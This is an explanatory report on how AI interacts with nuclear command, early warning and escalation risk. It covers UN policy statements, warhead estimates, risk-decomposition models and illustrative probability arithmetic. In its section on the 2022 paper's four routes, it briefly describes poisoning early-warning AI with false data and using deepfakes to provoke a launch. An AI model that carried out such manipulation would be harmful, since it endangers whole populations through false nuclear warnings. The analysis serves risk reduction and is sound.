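# AI, nuclear weapons and other strategic threats as a combined risk to international peace and security

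## What is meant by AI converging with nuclear weapons and other threats?

In July 2023 António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, asked governments to address the "cross-cutting risks posed by converging technologies". He included among those risks the technologies' "intersection with other threats, such as nuclear weapons". The request is part of one sentence in *A New Agenda for Peace* (2023), a UN policy brief whose subjects range from nuclear disarmament to peacekeeping and Security Council reform. It appears under Action 11, which covers new technologies and new places to fight, such as cyberspace and outer space.

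Technologies or threats converge when they interact so that each changes what the other can do. For example, software that searches satellite data for signs of a missile launch changes how fast a nuclear-armed state can react, and the state's weapons change how much a software error matters. People often also use the word for dangers that merely grow during the same decade, but that is not the meaning here. Combined risk is the risk of harm from several threats together, including their effects on one another. Whether it is larger than separate assessments would suggest is a further question, and partly a mathematical one.

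### One sentence in Action 11

The brief has no legal force. Guterres wrote it to help prepare for the Summit of the Future, a 2024 meeting of world leaders, and offered its recommendations for member states to consider. Its wording is good evidence of what the UN's most senior official thought governments should worry about, but it is not evidence that the worry is justified.

In this sentence, Guterres claims both that technologies are converging with one another and that they intersect with existing threats, such as nuclear weapons. He doesn't name the technologies. AI is the natural guess, since he mentions human control and algorithmic bias a few lines earlier, but the sentence could also refer to gene editing or anti-satellite weapons.

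The recommendations under Action 11 don't narrow it down. Guterres gives separate advice on five subjects:

- On cyberspace, he wants states to declare essential public infrastructure off-limits to malicious activity, and to set up an independent mechanism that holds states to account.
- On outer space, he proposes norms first and then negotiations on a treaty.
- On lethal autonomous weapons, which can kill without human involvement, he asks for a binding instrument by 2026.
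- On AI, he asks for national strategies, a multilateral process on military uses, and a global framework for data-driven tools in counter-terrorism.
- On biological risk, he asks for better preparation against releases of dangerous agents, whether natural, accidental or deliberate.

The intersection is discussed before the recommendations, but none of them addresses it. They do not cover AI in a nuclear command post, for example, or a cyberattack on a missile-warning satellite.

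Action 1, on eliminating nuclear weapons, does not mention AI either, though two passages come close to the subject. Guterres asks nuclear-armed states to take steps against mistakes and miscalculations, and he wants nuclear safeguards (the inspections that check whether civilian nuclear material stays civilian) to keep pace with technology. The closest thing to a cross-domain proposal is under Action 2, on diplomacy. There he suggests UN-backed arrangements for crisis communication and for managing incidents at sea, in the air, in cyberspace and in space, so that they do not escalate between major powers.

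Elsewhere in the United Nations brief, Guterres uses "converging" much more broadly. "Transnational threats are converging", he writes, and their mutually reinforcing effects exceed what any single state can manage. He is referring to climate change, criminal and terrorist groups, and deadly viruses. He explains how climate change contributes to conflict. Heat and erratic rain cut harvests, wreck infrastructure and displace communities, which adds to instability in places already at war. He doesn't explain how AI and nuclear weapons would reinforce each other. This is a gap, though it may be unfair to criticize the brief for it, since the document is meant to put topics on an agenda.

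### What Guterres told the Security Council

Guterres also raised the subject in person on 18 July 2023, before the brief was published, at the Security Council's first debate on AI. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), he called the interaction between AI and nuclear weapons, biotechnology, neurotechnology (tools that read or alter the nervous system) and robotics "deeply alarming". This time he named AI and the other technologies, but he again did not explain how they would interact.

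He then previewed the brief's recommendations on AI and autonomous weapons and, "in addition to" these, urged governments to agree that human agency and control are essential for nuclear weapons and "should never be withdrawn". This was his most concrete proposal on AI and nuclear weapons, and by his own account it was not among the recommendations in *A New Agenda for Peace*. Human control requires that people, not machines, make decisions on nuclear use and be able to stop them. States define it differently, and the General Assembly has since adopted its first resolution specifically on the risks of AI in nuclear command, as Kristensen and Korda (2026) note in *World nuclear forces*, in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

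Guterres also said AI is harder to govern than older strategic technologies because AI tools, unlike nuclear material or chemical and biological agents, are not physical and can cross the world leaving very little trace. He added that powerful models were already available to the public and that private companies led the field to a degree with few parallels. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, illustrated the underlying difficulty, which specialists call dual use, at the same UN Security Council meeting. He said an AI system that helps people understand biology may also help someone make a biological weapon.

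### Earlier and later versions of the idea

The term "AI convergence" was already in use within the UN system by 2019. *The new geopolitics of converging risks* (Pauwels, 2019), a study for the United Nations University, examined what it would mean for the UN's work on prevention. Eleonore Pauwels, a research fellow at the university, mainly wanted to know how the multilateral system could anticipate risks as AI merged with other dual-use technologies. Her *How Can Multilateralism Survive the Era of Artificial Intelligence?* listed these as biotechnology and genomics, neurotechnology, robotics, cybertechnology and manufacturing systems. The list includes three of the four items that alarmed Guterres in 2023, but not nuclear weapons.

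Pauwels worried about the diffusion of these technologies, which she described as decentralised, beyond state control and available to a wide range of actors. According to a blog summary of her study, *The UN and Prevention in Era of AI* (2019), her concerns extended beyond weapons to the damage she expected to politics, social cohesion and human well-being. She thought that states in the Global South would be the first vulnerable targets. She proposed a Global Foresight Observatory, a group of public and private bodies that a UN team would convene to work out scenarios in advance.

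The shared vocabulary doesn't prove that Guterres's drafters took the idea from Pauwels. Nuclear weapons also fit the idea poorly, because nine governments own all of them and guard them closely. Including them means the concern is not only that many people gain new powers, but also that a few states may lose control of, or confidence in, their nuclear forces.

*New Existential Risks to Human Civilization* (Waslekar, Greminger and colleagues, 2022) centres on that second concern. It was written in December 2022 for the Normandy P5 Initiative, a project for dialogue among the five permanent members of the Security Council. The paper criticises discussion of AI and nuclear weapons for generally leaving out other weapons of mass destruction, so it covers both AI with nuclear weapons and AI with biotechnology.

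Two American organisations have since taken up the term. *AI Convergence*, a policy page from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, uses "AI convergence" for the way AI can amplify the dual-use character of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber technology. This definition covers AI's effect on each technology separately. *Converging Risks* (2026) is from the Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists founded in 1945. It builds on meetings held with the Future of Life Institute, so the two sources are not wholly independent. It goes further than *AI Convergence* by describing AI as changing how global risks "emerge, spread, and interact". The claim that risks interact needs separate evidence, because AI could make both nuclear war and biological attack more likely without either danger affecting the other.

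### Nuclear weapons and the states that hold them

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, including 4,012 that were deployed, meaning they were on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The rest of the 12,187 were retired and awaiting dismantling.

| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total, including retired |
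|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

Kristensen and Korda's figures are less precise than they look. They are estimates based on public reports, observations of each state's forces, and how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium it has probably produced. The figures for warheads deployed by China and India are considerably uncertain. Estimating also became harder in February 2026, when New START, the last treaty under which Russia and the United States exchanged data on their strategic forces, expired without a replacement. Still, outsiders can estimate a state's stock of fissile material, and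 they have nothing equivalent to measure for AI software.

The total number of nuclear warheads worldwide is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired ones. The usable stockpile rose by roughly 130 in a year, partly because the estimates for Russia changed. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) forecasts that the total will probably start to rise too in the coming years.

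The number of warheads on alert matters more to the question of AI than the total number. Kristensen and Korda put 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high operational alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. In 2022, Waslekar and colleagues gave a figure of 2,800 warheads ready for launch within five to ten minutes of a decision by the American or Russian leader. The two figures may reflect different definitions as well as different years, but either way, thousands of weapons could be launched within minutes.

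### From warning to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack and transmit launch decisions. Early warning is the first stage, in which satellites, radars and analysts detect and assess a possible missile attack.

1. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a rocket launch. The US Department of Defense, whose assessment Kristensen and Korda report, believes that China's satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch.
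2. An alert goes to a command centre. In the Chinese case this takes three to four minutes.
3. Ground-based radars look for the same missiles in flight. Russia and the United States require detection by two independent methods before they authorise retaliation, a rule with the ungainly name of dual phenomenology.
4. Officers and analysts judge whether the attack is real and brief whoever has the authority to order a launch.
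5. That person decides, and any order travels to the crews of the missiles, submarines or bombers.

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine close to the coast takes much less. Detection, confirmation, judgement and decision must all happen within that time if a leader wants to fire before the warheads land. Software could in principle be used at any of these steps, and the danger depends a great deal on which one. A program that predicts when a radar needs a spare part is less dangerous than one used to warn a president of an attack.

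Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI now contributes to the development and operation of many nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. They currently assume that it is used mainly for support functions, such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and that it has no main role in the high-risk areas of launch authority, targeting and crisis advice. All nine nuclear-armed states keep their systems secret.

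The time pressure would matter less if every state were sure of its second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. An attacker that can't destroy its victim's whole arsenal risks nuclear retaliation, so it has little to gain from striking first, and a victim that is sure it can retaliate has no need to hurry. Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. A government that loses confidence in its second strike has a motive to fire early, before its weapons are destroyed, and perhaps to do so on a warning that later proves false.

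States protect their ability to launch a second strike by hiding weapons in submarines, moving them on trucks or burying them in silos. They can also plan to launch on warning, which China seems to be adding to its methods. China has long kept most of its warheads apart from their missiles, and it has a policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Kristensen and Korda say it may now be deploying a few dozen warheads, and they interpret this, together with a new early-warning system, as an attempt to strengthen its second strike. Launching on warning would make that second strike depend on a correct judgement within minutes.

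### Machine learning, language models and AI agents

Most current AI is built with machine learning. Engineers give a program a great many examples of a task, rather than rules for doing it, and a mathematical procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. The program can be very accurate on cases that resemble the examples but wrong in strange ways on others, and its makers often can't explain why. Clark, speaking to the UN Security Council, compared this to building engines without understanding the science of combustion.

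This problem is worse in the nuclear field because, as Waslekar and colleagues point out, there is very little real data on nuclear attacks, so developers may have to rely on computer simulations. A warning system trained on simulations learns what its designers imagined an attack would look like. It would be least reliable when accuracy mattered most, and a peacetime record of correct answers could not rule this out.

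A language model, of which ChatGPT is the best-known product, is a machine-learning system that developers train on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, and usually train further to follow instructions. It can summarise intelligence reports, write computer code or draft options for a commander. In a military headquarters it would be a form of decision support, which is software that sorts information or proposes options but leaves the decision to a human.

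An AI agent pursues a task over many steps by using software tools. It might search a network, read what it finds, write a program, run it, and try something else when that fails. This matters for convergence because an agent with access to a network can act before anyone has checked its output, whereas a model that only answers questions needs a person to act on the answer.

Waslekar and colleagues, writing weeks after ChatGPT's release, describe AI as machines that mimic abilities such as visual recognition, language processing and learning. For nuclear strategy, they single out machine learning and automation. Their argument is therefore based on speed, stealth and bad data, and does not depend on machines having plans of their own.

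### Four routes in the 2022 paper

Waslekar and colleagues sort the ways in which AI could contribute to nuclear use by how the disaster starts.

A nuclear conflict could start by accident if an autonomous early-warning system misreads a signal, or if the humans in charge trust its output over their own judgement and experience. The second failure is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An opposing view is that more machine input could reduce human error, which played a large part in most past close calls. This is a serious objection. Its strength depends on whether machines and people would make the same mistakes at the same moments, which can't be determined from a list of scenarios.

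A conventional war could also lead inadvertently to nuclear use. For example, one state might send an unmanned underwater vehicle to gather data, and its rival might mistake the vehicle for an attack on its nuclear submarines, even though the vehicle is working as designed. Fearing that it would lose its ability to retaliate, the rival might then use its nuclear weapons first.

A third party might set two states against each other. The paper's example is a deepfake video, fabricated to show one state preparing a nuclear attack. On its own, this seems the weakest of the scenarios, because a video does not produce matching signals on infrared satellites and radars. The paper describes data poisoning, in which someone feeds false data into the early-warning system itself, as the most dangerous version. Data poisoning is a more plausible cause of a launch because it corrupts the system that would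 otherwise expose a fake. However, if a state requires two independent detection methods, the attacker would have to corrupt both.

Finally, a state might act deliberately. AI could improve the tracking of missile silos, submarines and mobile launchers enough for conventional weapons to destroy them. Waslekar and colleagues find this especially destabilising because a conventional threat is much more credible than a nuclear one. The threatened state might capitulate, or use its nuclear weapons before it lost them.

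The routes overlap, as the paper acknowledges, because an accident on one side can prompt a deliberate strike from the other. The paper also reports that experts disagree about which of these risks are immediate, which are plausible only in the distant future, and which are theory or science fiction. Some of the dangers it lists have little to do with AI. Hypersonic missiles, for example, are hard to track mainly because they manoeuvre through the atmosphere.

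Waslekar and colleagues discuss three biological developments, but only one, the use of AI to help create new pathogens, connects directly with both AI and weapons. The other two are gene editing before birth and the mixing of human genes with those of other species. Waslekar and colleagues warn that a global war in which states used AI in nuclear weapons and in new biological ones could end the human species. This warning is about how bad such a war would be, and does not address whether a biological threat would make nuclear use more likely, or the other way round.

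## When is a combined risk larger than the separate risks suggest?

Analysts can assess two dangers separately and add up the results if neither affects how likely or how severe the other is. If one does, they also need to study the combined risk. The interaction counts as compounding if it makes the combined risk larger than the separate assessments suggest, but some interactions make it smaller.

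### Four ways in which threats interact

In a chain, one event triggers another. Chinese pressure on Philippine vessels near Second Thomas Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea, could lead to a clash that brings in the United States through its defence treaty with the Philippines, so that two nuclear-armed states are involved. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, call this a direct legal pathway to a great-power confrontation.

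A common cause makes several failures more likely at once, even though none of them triggers the others. The Russian and American rule that two independent methods must detect an attack gives protection only if the methods fail for different reasons. If one AI model interpreted both the satellite and radar data, a single flaw could produce matching errors. This design is hypothetical, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that failures may become correlated when institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure.

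One threat can also reduce the capacity to respond to another. Kempkey and colleagues cite the political scientist Scott Sagan's account of a rushed alert at Malmstrom Air Force Base during the Cold War. Only one launch control centre was working and the missiles had no coded locks, so a single crew could have launched them without authority. The Air Force had weakened its protection against unauthorised launch in its hurry to prepare for a Soviet attack.

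In a feedback loop between rivals, each side's reaction gives the other a reason to react again. After drones proved decisive in Ukraine, militaries elsewhere moved money into autonomous systems and AI-assisted command, which pressures their rivals to do the same. It is much less clear that this makes war more likely. Cheap drones may favour the defender, which would be stabilising. Kempkey and colleagues also report the defence analyst Paul Scharre's objection that military AI spending is growing far too slowly to count as an arms race.

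### A worked example

Two events are independent if one happening does not change the chance of the other. The chance that both happen is then the product of their separate probabilities. If the events are not independent, it is the probability of the first multiplied by the conditional probability of the second, which is the chance of the second given that the first has happened. This can be very different from the product of the separate probabilities.

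The following example uses invented numbers. In a given period, there is a 10% chance of a crisis between two nuclear-armed states and a 10% chance of a serious false warning of attack. The chance of nuclear use is 5% if both occur and 0.1% if only the false warning occurs. A crisis without a false warning could also lead to nuclear use, but the example leaves that out.

Suppose first that crises and false warnings are independent. The chance of both is 10% of 10%, or 1%, which leaves a 9% chance of a false warning outside a crisis. The chance of nuclear use is then 1% × 5% plus 9% × 0.1%, or 5.9 in 10,000.

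Now suppose that false warnings are three times as likely in a crisis, perhaps because forces are moving in ways the warning software has never processed. Their probability during a crisis is then 30%, but the overall rate stays at 10%, so they must be a little rarer in calm periods. The chance of both events rises to 3%, and the chance of nuclear use rises to 15.7 in 10,000. If leaders also have less time to decide, and this doubles the 5% to 10%, the chance of nuclear use rises to 30.7 in 10,000.

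| Invented case | False warning, given a crisis | Nuclear use, given both | Total per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent events | 10% | 5% | 5.9 |
| False warnings cluster in crises | 30% | 5% | 15.7 |
| They cluster, and leaders have less time | 30% | 10% | 30.7 |
| AI makes them rarer in crises | 5% | 5% | about 3.5 |

The total risk has risen about fivefold, even though the chance of a crisis and the chance of a false warning are both still 10%. A team that counted only crises and a team that counted only false warnings would each report no change.

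The two changes also add more risk together than they do separately. Shorter decision time alone would add 5 in 10,000 to the risk in the independent case, and clustering alone would add 9.8. Together they would add 24.8, because the doubled danger applies to three times as many coincidences.

The last row of the table shows the opposite case. Suppose AI helps analysts dismiss errors when they matter most, and so cuts the chance of a false warning in a crisis to 5%. If the overall rate stays at 10%, the total falls to about 3.5 in 10,000, so this interaction between AI and nuclear risk makes the world safer.

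The arithmetic fits in one line. Let *c* be the chance of a crisis, *f* the overall chance of a false warning and *q* the chance of a false warning given a crisis. Let *a* be the chance of nuclear use if both occur and *b* the chance if only the false warning occurs. Then:

total = *f* × *b* + *c* × *q* × (*a* − *b*)

Separate assessments provide *c* and *f*, but neither provides *q*. If the other invented numbers keep their original values, the total can range from 1 in 10,000, if false warnings never occur in a crisis, to 50 in 10,000, if they occur in every crisis.

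A warning system could become more dangerous even as its overall rate of false warnings falls. Suppose new software halves that rate to 5% but makes false warnings cluster in crises, where the rate is 30%. The total comes to 15.2 in 10,000, more than two and a half times the original figure. This is another reason to be cautious about accuracy figures from peacetime. The example can't show whether real warning software would behave this way, which is an empirical question.

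Chains and common causes both affect *q*, since either can make crises and false warnings coincide more often. A loss of capacity to respond mainly affects *a*. Feedback between rivals can instead raise *c* and *f* over several years. Separate assessments would then show the increase, though they might not show that each rival was contributing to the other's.

### Published attempts to break down the risk

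The simplest formula in use defines risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence. The Federation of American Scientists adopts it for AI and global security, but warns that it is a rule of thumb because the three factors are not independent. For instance, attackers adapt to defences, so reducing one vulnerability may redirect the threat towards another. AI may change all three factors at once. If it raised each of them by half, the product would be about 3.4 times as large. Nobody has measured such an increase, and it is unclear what units a measurement would use.

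Engineers have a more detailed method, probabilistic risk assessment, for disasters that have not yet happened. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* explains that it analyses the sequences of events that could lead to such a disaster. The nuclear power and spaceflight industries use it, but Hellman sees significant challenges in applying it to the failure of nuclear deterrence.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a fault tree to model how false alarms could lead to nuclear war between the United States and Russia. A fault tree is a diagram with the disaster at the top and the events that could produce it underneath. The model multiplies probabilities where several conditions must all hold, and adds rates where any one of several events would be enough. For each type of alarm, it multiplies the number of alarms per year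 by the chance that an alarm looks serious enough to reach a national leader, and by the chance that the leader then orders a launch.

The paper's preprint gives a mean annual probability of about 2% for a mistaken launch by either state, with a median of 0.9%. The mean falls to about 1% if leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis. Crises therefore account for roughly half of the modelled risk, although the inputs imply that the two states spend only about 0.16% of their time in one, or some 14 hours in an average year. An hour of crisis in this model is hundreds of times as dangerous as an hour of calm.

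The inputs vary a great deal in quality:

- The alarm rates come from American records for 1977 to 1983, with between 43 and 255 lower-level alarms a year and either zero or two serious ones.
- The chance of a crisis comes from earlier work by Hellman. The most likely value, 2% a year, amounts to counting the Cuban missile crisis as the only one in 50 years, and the upper bound of 6% allows for three.
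- The chance that a leader would launch on a false alarm has no record behind it, because no leader has ever done so.

The 90% range for the annual probability runs from 0.02% to 7%, a factor of 350. Barrett and colleagues note that their median is close to Hellman's estimate of about 1% a year for nuclear war from all sources. The match is weak confirmation because they used his crisis rate and their figure covers only one type of cause.

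The model by Barrett and colleagues includes one important interaction: during a crisis, but not in calm periods, it counts an alarm that officers have not yet resolved as possible evidence of attack. Apart from such explicit conditions, they treat the variables as uncorrelated and assume that false indications arrive at a constant average rate, which rules out the clustering in the worked example. They also take the probability of a crisis as given, so in the model an alarm on one side can't deepen the crisis for the other.

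Five years later, two of the same researchers declined to estimate probabilities because they thought the estimates would need considerable guesswork and would probably be quite mistaken. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) instead sets out 14 interrelated scenarios, including escalation from a conventional war and a nuclear terrorist attack that one state mistakes for an attack by another state, along with 60 historical incidents. A RAND report on inadvertent nuclear conflict likewise sets out three routes, using simple fault trees, and one of the routes starts with a false alarm.

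Kempkey and colleagues bring AI into the decomposition explicitly. Their subject is conflict that isn't directly between great powers, such as civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states, and they ask whether it makes a great-power war more likely. They write the direct route as a product of four terms:

rate of smaller conflicts × rate of great-power involvement × rate of escalation × (1 − rate of de-escalation)

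The paper calls the result the probability of great-power war given a smaller conflict, but the result also includes the rate of smaller conflicts, which strictly a conditional probability should not. The decomposition is still useful because it shows where AI might affect the risk. For example, cheap autonomous weapons could draw patrons into a conflict, and fabricated videos could make de-escalation harder.

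A second formula covers indirect effects. It multiplies the existing rate of great-power crises, and the rate at which such crises become wars, by an "instability effect". A value of 1.0 means smaller conflicts make no difference, and a higher value means they are destabilising on balance. Many small wars could raise this background risk even if none of them escalated, which the first formula does not include.

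Neither formula yields a number. Kempkey and colleagues base their judgements on existing literature and historical cases, and express them on a British intelligence scale that ties words such as "likely" to numerical ranges. These words describe how confident they are that a term will rise or fall, not how much it will change. More escalation may therefore be "likely" as AI advances even if the increase is tiny. They say the overall effect of proxy wars may be small.

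They also report an interaction that could reduce risk. A great power that fights through proxies can deny its role, which makes it easier for its rival to hold back, so deeper involvement may come with less escalation. Their example is Russia's use of proxies in the Donbas from 2014. The dangerous escalation with NATO came in 2022, when Russia abandoned that approach and invaded openly. One case can't establish the pattern, but it is a reason not to assume that the terms of a product rise together.

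Kempkey and colleagues do not model interactions between their routes to war. As they acknowledge, this understates the total risk where the routes reinforce each other, and overstates it where one trend, such as the spread of AI capabilities, drives several routes and is counted more than once. A shared cause can raise or lower the chance of a disaster, depending on whether the disaster requires all of the failures or only one. Suppose two failures each have a 10% chance, and a shared cause makes them always happen together instead of independently. The chance of the disaster rises from 1% to 10% if it requires both failures, but falls from 19% to 10% if either is enough.

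### Why the conditional probabilities are so uncertain

Booker describes assessing the failure of nuclear deterrence as a "data-poor problem" in a chapter on the topic. Conditional probabilities are even harder to estimate, because each condition excludes part of an already short record. Of the many years without nuclear war, few included a superpower crisis, and fewer still included both a crisis and a serious false warning. If an AI system must also have played a part, almost no historical cases remain, since most of them predate modern machine learning.

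Barrett and colleagues consider the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, in which no inadvertent nuclear war occurred between the United States and Russia. At the usual 95% confidence level, this record is compatible with any annual probability of such a war up to about 8%. The same method applied to three crises that all ended without nuclear war gives an upper limit of about 63% per crisis, so these data cannot distinguish three lucky escapes from three crises with hardly any danger.

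Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case from which to estimate the chance that a leader would launch on a false alarm. In 1995, a leader explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response and did not launch. When an event has never happened, they begin by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, then adjust for the cases in which it could have happened but didn't. With one such case, this procedure gives an average of one in three and a 90% range from about 3% to 78%. With ten, the average would be one in twelve. The one-in-three estimate therefore comes mostly from the starting assumption. In their model, a lower rate of past alarms also raises the estimated chance that any one alarm leads to a launch, because there are fewer recorded alarms that ended without one.

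Even the few relevant cases are disputed. During the Cuban missile crisis, American forces dropped depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, the commander ordered his crew to ready the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to permit the launch. In others, the submarine never came close to firing. Baum and colleagues use the episode to show that the record is ambiguous, and cite one study that finds many near misses since 1945 and another that finds none. An analyst's estimate of how dangerous crises are will depend on which account the analyst accepts.

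The Cold War's proxy wars raise a similar difficulty, because there were dozens and none became a direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the pressure to escalate was real and that successful crisis management contained it. They support this with a study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed itself to defending an ally. In 41.4% of them, the adversary escalated despite the commitment. This is evidence that the pressure existed, but the risk of superpower war is a product of several factors, and it could have been close to zero because any one of them was. The absence of such a war alone can't show whether leaders were skilful or the danger was smaller than it seemed, and the distinction matters if AI weakens crisis management in particular.

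Some links in the chain may still be measurable. The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) suggests that narrow questions, such as how often a particular radiation detector gives a false positive, may be easier to answer than the question of overall risk. Researchers could similarly ask how often a warning program errs on unfamiliar data, or how often officers accept its output when it is wrong. They still could not predict what a president would do, but they would have an estimate based on evidence for one part of the chain instead of a guess.

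### A test for claims of compounding

Anyone who claims that risks compound must identify the link between them, its direction and the evidence for it. Identifying the link means saying which event or technology changes the probability or severity of which other event. "AI that tracks submarines makes a state more likely to fire early in a crisis" meets this requirement, whether or not it is true, but "AI and nuclear weapons are converging" does not. The direction must be stated because the same technology may both raise and lower the risk, as AI does when it speeds up an attack and also helps an analyst to recognise a false alarm.

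Evidence for a combined risk has to concern the link between the separate risks. Showing that AI is improving and that nuclear crises are dangerous does not show that the two are connected. Sienicki and Sienicki apply a similar rule to paths towards human extinction, where evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) recommends calculating the probability of a scenario as a series of conditional probabilities, and cautions that each added detail makes the scenario less likely. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 50% chance of happening once the previous one has happened, the whole scenario has about a 3% chance. There may be many such scenarios, so the low probability of each is no reason to dismiss them all, but a longer, more detailed chain needs more evidence than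 a short one.

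## How could AI in nuclear command and early warning lead to nuclear use?

AI could make a false warning of nuclear attack more likely, make it more convincing, or leave people less time to find the mistake. It could also have the opposite effects, depending largely on the task. Lin (2025), in *Some Principles for Reducing Catastrophic Risk*, considers using AI to spell-check emails at US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear operations, clearly benign and giving ChatGPT the launch codes clearly bad, and the disputed uses lie between these two.

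### AI's possible tasks, from sensors to missiles

Computers have helped watch for nuclear attack since the early Cold War. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) recounts that by the 1970s American warning satellites automatically recognised the infrared signature of a missile. Software of that era mostly followed rules that people wrote. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) calls this rule-based AI and distinguishes it from deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind language models. Rule-based programs work well in situations their designers planned for but are unreliable in others. Deep-learning models cope with more varied data but can give wrong answers with high confidence.

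In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) held a workshop for 30 specialists in nuclear weapons and AI. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that they broadly agreed these systems already include AI, mainly in early warning and signal processing. Its US example is rule-based software that combines data from several command centres. FAS thinks the United States is probably exploring machine learning as well, but finds it unclear whether the country is considering generative AI, which produces new text or images.

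Newer methods have reached the testing stage in sensor analysis. The US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with using AI to tell missile trajectories apart in cluttered data, and Hays also mentions work on distinguishing real threats from space debris and reflected sunlight. Threat assessment is harder because it means deciding whether a launch is an attack. For this task, Saltini lists mostly possible uses, such as spotting launch preparations in satellite images or telling one type of attack from another.

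Planners prepare menus of nuclear options in advance, using data on both sides' forces, geography and likely threats. The workshop participants counted planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier uses of AI. They wanted any data used in planning to come from observation instead of theory. Decision-support tools would be used during a crisis. Hays describes tools that would simulate an adversary's reactions and point out options a commander might miss, much like a war game in near real time.

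In communications, AI could detect jamming and reroute messages faster than a human operator. It could also help check that an order is authentic. This would bring AI close to the controls on the weapons themselves, most of which have electronic locks that only an authorised code can open. The locks deliberately slow the process so that people can check it, and Hays thinks this could conflict with software built for speed.

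Finally, AI could steer the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, discusses nuclear-armed vehicles that could avoid obstacles, identify targets or wait in an area for a long time. It recommends banning fully autonomous ones until the technology is better understood. It also advises against automated retaliation, in which a machine would launch without a human order.

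### The American plan to connect nuclear and conventional command

The United States wants to link the sensors, commanders and weapons of all its armed services in one network, called Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2, or CJADC2 when it includes allies). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises the Defense Department's 2022 strategy, which has three parts, "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI mainly serves the second, by sorting and analysing incoming information. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) into the network.

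The intention is documented, but there is much less public evidence that AI-processed data from this network reaches nuclear commanders. Hays says CJADC2 focuses on conventional operations but has tools relevant to NC3, and that the Air Force's contribution, the Advanced Battle Management System, is not formally part of nuclear operations. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office was still recommending that the department develop a framework to guide its investments and measure its progress.

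The plan would increase entanglement, the use of the same satellites, networks or bases for both nuclear and conventional forces. Engineers might approve a program for conventional use, where an occasional error is tolerable, and its output might then reach nuclear commanders without anyone having decided to use the program in nuclear command. The workshop participants had a similar worry about models spreading into unintended uses.

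Responsibility for American missile warning is already divided between two commands. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, Space Command has the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the system that fuses their data, while Strategic Command remains responsible for the integrity of the whole warning system. New fusion software at Space Command could therefore change the reliability of a warning system for which Strategic Command is responsible.

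General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He promised that a human would stay "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. Congress has also stated in law that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. But the Federation of American Scientists knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging a proposed use of AI, and its participants knew of no process for doing so.

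### What is known about the other nuclear-armed states

The United States is the most open of the nuclear-armed states about AI in nuclear command and early warning. Kimball (2026) wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, a September 2026 editorial for the Arms Control Association, that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to integrate AI into their nuclear command systems, but he did not name a Chinese or Russian system that uses it. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. They find that AI "has not yet been directly associated" with the early-warning systems that a state needs to launch on warning, although several states have explored the idea.

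Most of the following comes from Su and colleagues and Saltini.

| State | Public evidence | What analysts infer |
|---|---|---|
| China | Chinese experts discuss opaque AI in nuclear control systems as a danger; a retired rocket-force officer says China can retaliate before enemy weapons land | A growing network of warning satellites and radars feeds joint command posts; any use of AI in it is unconfirmed |
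| Russia | Russian experts broadly agree that humans should decide on nuclear use; no official statement like the American one as of early 2025 | It is probably considering AI in or around NC3 |
| France and United Kingdom | A joint paper with the United States in 2022 supports human involvement in nuclear decisions | They are probably considering AI in or around NC3 |
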